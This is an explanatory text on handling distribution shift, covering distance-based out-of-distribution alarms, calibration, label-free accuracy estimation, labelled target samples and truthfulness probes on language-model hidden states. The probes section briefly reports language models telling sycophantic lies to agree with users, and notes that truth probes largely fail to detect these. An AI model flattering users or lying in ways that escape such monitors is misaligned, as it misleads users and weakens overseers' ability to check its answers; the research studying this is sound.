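Someone applying a model to new data can use it as it is, recalibrate it so that its confidence matches how often it is right, adapt it by changing the head or the encoder, or abstain, leaving some or all of the inputs to a person. Unlabelled data can show that something has changed, but choosing between these options usually requires some labelled target examples.

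### What a distance alarm can tell

A simple safeguard is an alarm that goes off when an embedding is too far from the source embeddings, measured, for example, by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose a machine decides which tomatoes a farm can sell. All the unsellable tomatoes in its training data were green, so the encoder kept only redness. Unripe tomatoes have embeddings between −0.1 and 0.1, ripe ones between 0.9 and 1.1, and the decision boundary is at 0.5. The alarm goes off if an embedding is more than 0.1 from every source embedding.

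| Target tomato | Embedding | Distance to source | Alarm | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, under a brighter lamp | 1.4 | 0.3 | yes | sell (right) |
| Ripe, with mould | 1.0 | about 0 | no | sell (wrong) |

A stricter threshold wouldn't catch the mouldy tomato, because the encoder discarded the texture that distinguishes it from a good one.

Real encoders fail in the same way. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. No distance measure can recover a difference that is absent from the embeddings, and in ImageNet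 networks even a linear classifier trained on both familiar images and outliers could not fully separate the harder outliers from the familiar images.

Other recent work also finds that inputs only slightly different from the training data are the hardest to detect. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods easily detect very different images but tend to miss new classes from the same domain. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares detectors on models trained in different ways and finds that they generally do worst on outliers close in meaning to the training classes. When those outliers were excluded, the pairing of model and detector accounted for about a third of the variation in scores, so a detector that suits one model may not suit another.

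How hard an outlier is to detect depends on more than its similarity to the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found that detection performance in medical and industrial images varied with the colour of an artefact. Performance dropped more for embedding-based detectors than for confidence-based ones.

An alarm is therefore a good reason to send an input to a person, but a prediction shouldn't be trusted just because no alarm went off. The alarm rate over many inputs is more informative than a single alarm. If 5% of source scans and 40% of new scans set off the alarm, the data have clearly changed, but labels are still needed to find out whether the alarms coincide with mistakes. If accuracy in a labelled target sample falls as distance grows, a distance threshold is a sensible rule for abstaining. Otherwise, the threshold rejects inputs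 without making the remaining predictions more accurate.

### Confidence under shift

A model can also abstain when its confidence is low. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a doctor's review, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. A 90% confidence threshold achieves this only if the model's confidence is well calibrated on the target data.

The invented example below shows how a shift can raise the expected calibration error (ECE). In it, 100 predictions fall into two bins, and the shift changes the accuracy but not the confidence.

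| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% confidence | 60 | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 90% or below | 40 | 70% | 65% | 50% |

On the source, the gaps are 0 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. On the target, the gaps are 15 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17. A system that answers only the top 60 makes 12 mistakes on the target, compared with 3 on the source.

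Under a real shift, a model's confidence often falls, as the drift towards a constant output would suggest, but its accuracy usually falls further. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a digit classifier trained on two collections and tested on a third had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.015 on the source and 0.162 on the target.

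Some newer image models don't fit this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones. On ImageNet, the recent networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while that of the older networks was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The recent networks became better calibrated because the shift lowered their accuracy towards their confidence.

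This also explains how recalibrating on source data can worsen calibration after a shift. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 80% confidence on the source, and recalibration raises its confidence to 86%. A shift then lowers accuracy by ten points, to 76%, and confidence by four. The original model's confidence is now 76%, which matches its accuracy, while the recalibrated model's is 82%, six points too high. Hekler and colleagues saw this effect in a network called EVA. On the two strongest levels of image corruption, temperature scaling fitted to clean images left the ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no recalibration.

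In other cases, recalibrating on source data does little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling changed the expected calibration error of a satellite-image model under simulated cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. As with the blood-cell probes, clean source data contain no information about how large the correction for the target data should be.

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even as the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions, which makes them more dangerous. If a model makes ten predictions with 80% confidence and nine are right, raising its confidence to 90% reduces the ECE from 0.10 to zero, but it also raises confidence in the one wrong prediction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found this problem on chest X-rays. Temperature scaling fitted to one collection barely improved the ECE on another, and it raised confidence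 in wrong predictions in all four combinations of model and disease. The paper recommends reporting confidence in wrong predictions alongside the ECE.

Some choices generally improve calibration under shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained encoders were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both source and shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several models also helped, especially if each model was recalibrated first. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the recalibration data helped most. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the source data, so a developer who expects little shift may not want these changes.

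### Estimating accuracy without labels

Confidence can also provide an estimate of accuracy on an unlabelled target. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out source data, for example 90%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 90% of those source examples exceed.
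3. Use the share of target examples above the same threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data as the share of examples whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on labelled source data. If the threshold is 0.62 and 74% of target images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 74%. In the paper's experiments on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

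Another method compares the predictions of several networks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on source data and on target data. When source and target accuracy lie on a straight line after the probit transformation, source and target agreement usually lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. The average error was at most two percentage points on datasets where the relation held.

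The quality of the fit gives a partial warning. The agreement line had an R² of 0.995 on the satellite images of FMoW, but only 0.424 on iWildCam and 0.226 on Camelyon17. Accuracy doesn't fit a line closely on those two datasets either. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks, so the method isn't suitable for nearest-neighbour classifiers or decision trees.

Both methods can fail completely on the number line. The source classes are at 0 and 4, with the boundary at 2. If a shift moves both classes by 5, they lie at 5 and 9, farther from the boundary than any source point. A classifier whose confidence grows with that distance is very confident about every shifted point, so ATC estimates 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is 50%. Two classifiers with boundaries at 1.9 and 2.1 also agree on every shifted point, so checking their agreement doesn't detect the errors either.

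Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data can work for every shift. The source data and unlabelled target data determine accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines the target labels. The earlier pneumonia example shows why. A shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without, and a classifier predicts pneumonia whenever there is a shadow. Shadows appear on 13.5% of X-rays in summer and 31% in winter.

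- If pneumonia has become more common and looks the same as before (label shift), 30% of patients now have it. Accuracy is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 87%.
- If shadows have become more common but each one indicates pneumonia as often as before (covariate shift), accuracy is 0.31 × 0.296 + 0.69 × 0.988 = 77%.

The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, so any method that gives the right answer in one gives the wrong answer in the other.

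The largest comparison, *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual accuracy across models for the two methods above.

| Target | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
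| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of sick women) | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods work best on synthetic corruptions, the shifts that earlier papers used most. On the two medical datasets, choosing the model with the highest agreement-based estimate would tend to select a worse model.

Changes in class proportions are a further problem. Sharma and Tapadiva tried to choose the best blood-cell encoder from the entropy of its average prediction on unlabelled images. This worked when cell types were equally common but failed consistently when they were not. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related tendency of models trained on unbalanced data to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Its tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence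 of each class separately and combines several confidence scores. MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and can also estimate recall and F1. But it fits its corrections to source data, so they must still hold on the target data.

A wrong accuracy estimate can do harm if the system acts on it. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) used estimated accuracy to recalibrate networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On two real graphs, both ATC and agreement gave estimates far above the true accuracy, which moved the model's confidence in the wrong direction. With the true accuracy, a single temperature was enough in every case tested. Label-free estimates are therefore better for deciding when to collect new labels than for replacing those labels.

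### Probes on language models

Large language models also compute embeddings, usually called hidden states, at every layer. Researchers train probes on these vectors to predict whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is correct. A useful probe needs to work on topics, formats and languages absent from its training data.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. They did as badly on statements that followed a prompt asking for dishonesty, where a true statement went against the user's expectation.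 A probe trained on these statements scored about 0.28 on the ordinary ones, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to recognise correct answers to seven sets of questions. The probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and questions in biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six sets still performed substantially worse on the seventh.

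Ying and colleagues also found that one probe trained on all their datasets worked well on every one. This appears to conflict with the result above, but their probe had labelled examples from each dataset, whereas Azizian and colleagues left out the dataset they tested on. When Azizian and colleagues included it, their pooled probe also performed almost as well as the specialised ones. A single probe can evidently cover many domains, but neither experiment shows that it will work on a domain for which it had no labels.

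Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because the tasks form separate clusters, and they show these clusters in a t-SNE plot. This is weak evidence, since image classifiers can transfer between clearly separated domains. The directions of the probes are more informative. Ying and colleagues measured the similarity between two probes' weights, giving more influence to directions in which the test data vary. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But it requires a probe trained on the target data, and anyone with the labels to train one could test the source probe directly.

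A failed probe also doesn't prove that the hidden states have lost the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail even when another linear probe could still recover the truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by training and testing new probes on statements altered with typos, unusual word order or translation. On simple statements, probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the wording became less familiar to the model. The decline appeared in four model families and with both linear and non-linear probes. It also appeared for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. This looks like a partial loss of class separation, because retraining the probe did not restore the original score.

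Transfer between languages has been more successful in some cases. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in three models. Probes trained on English or Hindi reached AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.991. On average, the English probes scored 0.043 lower than probes trained on Hinglish, and the Hindi probes scored 0.017 higher. Hinglish shares vocabulary with both source languages, so this is an easier shift than most.

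*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors trained on English to spot false answers did worse on other languages, and that training on English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu together largely removed the loss. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between English and Arabic in six models. Every model did worse across languages than within one, but models designed for many languages lost less than those specialised in Arabic. The researchers also rescaled each language's features separately, which removes some of the displacement between languages but requires a batch of unlabelled examples from the target language.

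### What counts as outside the training data?

The developer of a small classifier can compare new inputs with its training set. Developers who build on a large language model usually can't, because most companies don't disclose their training data. These developers can measure how far an input is from their own labelled examples, but an input far from those may have been common in pre-training.

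Haller and colleagues used perplexity as a substitute. If u₁, …, u_N are the tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1}) ),

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and less familiar text has a higher value. They checked this measure on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data. But perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, so a popular misconception can have a low perplexity and still be false.

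Broad pre-training has made inputs such as sketches more familiar and improved calibration, but it has not solved the problem of distribution shift. *OODBench* (2026) reports that every vision-language model it tested scored significantly lower on its harder shifted images than on ordinary ones, and that such models can be wrong with high confidence. A scoring model helped select the shifted images, so part of the drop may come from that selection. Results on web images don't necessarily carry over to specialised fields. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the networks were old or new.

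### What a labelled sample buys

Even unlimited unlabelled data can't replace a labelled sample without further assumptions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about systems that output a set of possible classes, chosen to contain the right one with a given probability, such as 90%. A set of all the classes always contains the right one but is useless. If both the inputs and their relation to the labels may have changed, the probability that a smaller set contains the right class has to be measured on labelled examples from the new distribution or justified by an assumption.

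Suppose a hospital labels 200 randomly chosen target scans, each from a different patient, and the model classifies 170 correctly. The estimated accuracy is p = 85%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.85 ± 1.96 √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.85 ± 0.05,

or 80% to 90%. If the hospital needs at least 75%, this sample is large enough. If it needs 85%, the result is inconclusive. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 50 scans would give a margin of about 10 points and 800 would give 2.5.

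Measuring recall on a rare class takes more labels. If only 20 of the 200 patients are sick and the model detects 16 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92% (by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better). Several scans of one patient also give less information than the same number of scans from different patients, because the model's errors on them tend to coincide.

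### A procedure for deciding

1. **Set the requirements.** Decide on the lowest acceptable accuracy and recall, and on the cost of a mistake compared with a human review, before seeing any results.
2. **Label a random target sample.** Set half of it aside for the final test, keeping all the examples from one patient or source in the same half. If a class is rare, label extra examples of it and report its recall separately.
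3. **Score the unchanged model.** Compute its accuracy, its recall for each class and its calibration error. Record the distance to the source for every example.
4. **Locate the fault.** If the accuracy is too low, train a new head on target labels, using cross-validation, and compare it with the original. Run the source vote and the target vote as well.
5. **Choose a remedy** from the table below.
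6. **Test the chosen version once** on the half set aside. If it misses the requirements, abstain or collect more labels.
7. **Monitor the model in use.** Label a new sample when the alarm rate or the estimated accuracy changes, and at regular intervals even if neither does, because concept shift may affect neither.

| Result on the labelled sample | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration are good enough | none found | use the model |
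| Accuracy is good enough, but confidence is not | poor calibration | recalibrate on target labels |
| The original head fails, but a new head succeeds | displacement or a bad head | adapt with the new head, or try re-centring |
| The new head and the target vote both fail | mixed classes, hard inputs or too few labels | retrain the encoder if there are many labels, and otherwise abstain |
| Mistakes are concentrated among distant or low-confidence inputs | part of the target is unfamiliar | use the model on the rest and abstain on those |

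The number of labels also limits the choice of remedy. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a flexible model retrained on a few target examples can overfit and become confidently wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over all inputs, it may be better to keep the original model and estimate only its accuracy. With 100 labels, a hospital can estimate accuracy to within about ten percentage points but can't reliably retrain a large encoder.
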